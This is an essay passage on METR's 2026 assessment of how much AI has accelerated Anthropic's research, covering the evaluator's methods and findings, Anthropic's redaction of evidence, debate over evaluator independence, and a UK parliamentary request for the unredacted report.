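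The first big test came three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

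Readers can't check most of the reasoning in this assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. For this assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and describe roughly what was missing.

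The assessment still made public information that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August the company wrote in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, calling it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

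That public disagreement is the best answer to Gyges, who argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic's staff and too dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accounting firm would have to keep such people off an audit. But an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have published a finding that undercut the company's own report. The objection about access is harder to answer, because although Anthropic would attract criticism if it withdrew METR's access, nothing in the arrangement prevents it from doing so.

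Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that other researchers need to see and debate the evidence about an AI system's risks, and that even an independent evaluator's opinion can't replace this. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to do it, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights.

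Anthropic has already lost some trust by refusing to share the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full assessment in November. White declined on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day that White's reasoning "reinforces concerns" that AI companies put competition before public safety (White, 2026; Byrne, 2026; both titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

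Byrne can't tell from outside whether Anthropic is withholding the document to protect the public or its market position, because both reasons support the same decision. Details that would help a careless rival move faster are dangerous to publish and also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. But Byrne has a strong case for his proposed compromise, that Anthropic give the committee a confidential copy by 11 December. Members of Parliament don't build AI models, so if they kept the document secret, neither reason would justify withholding it from them.
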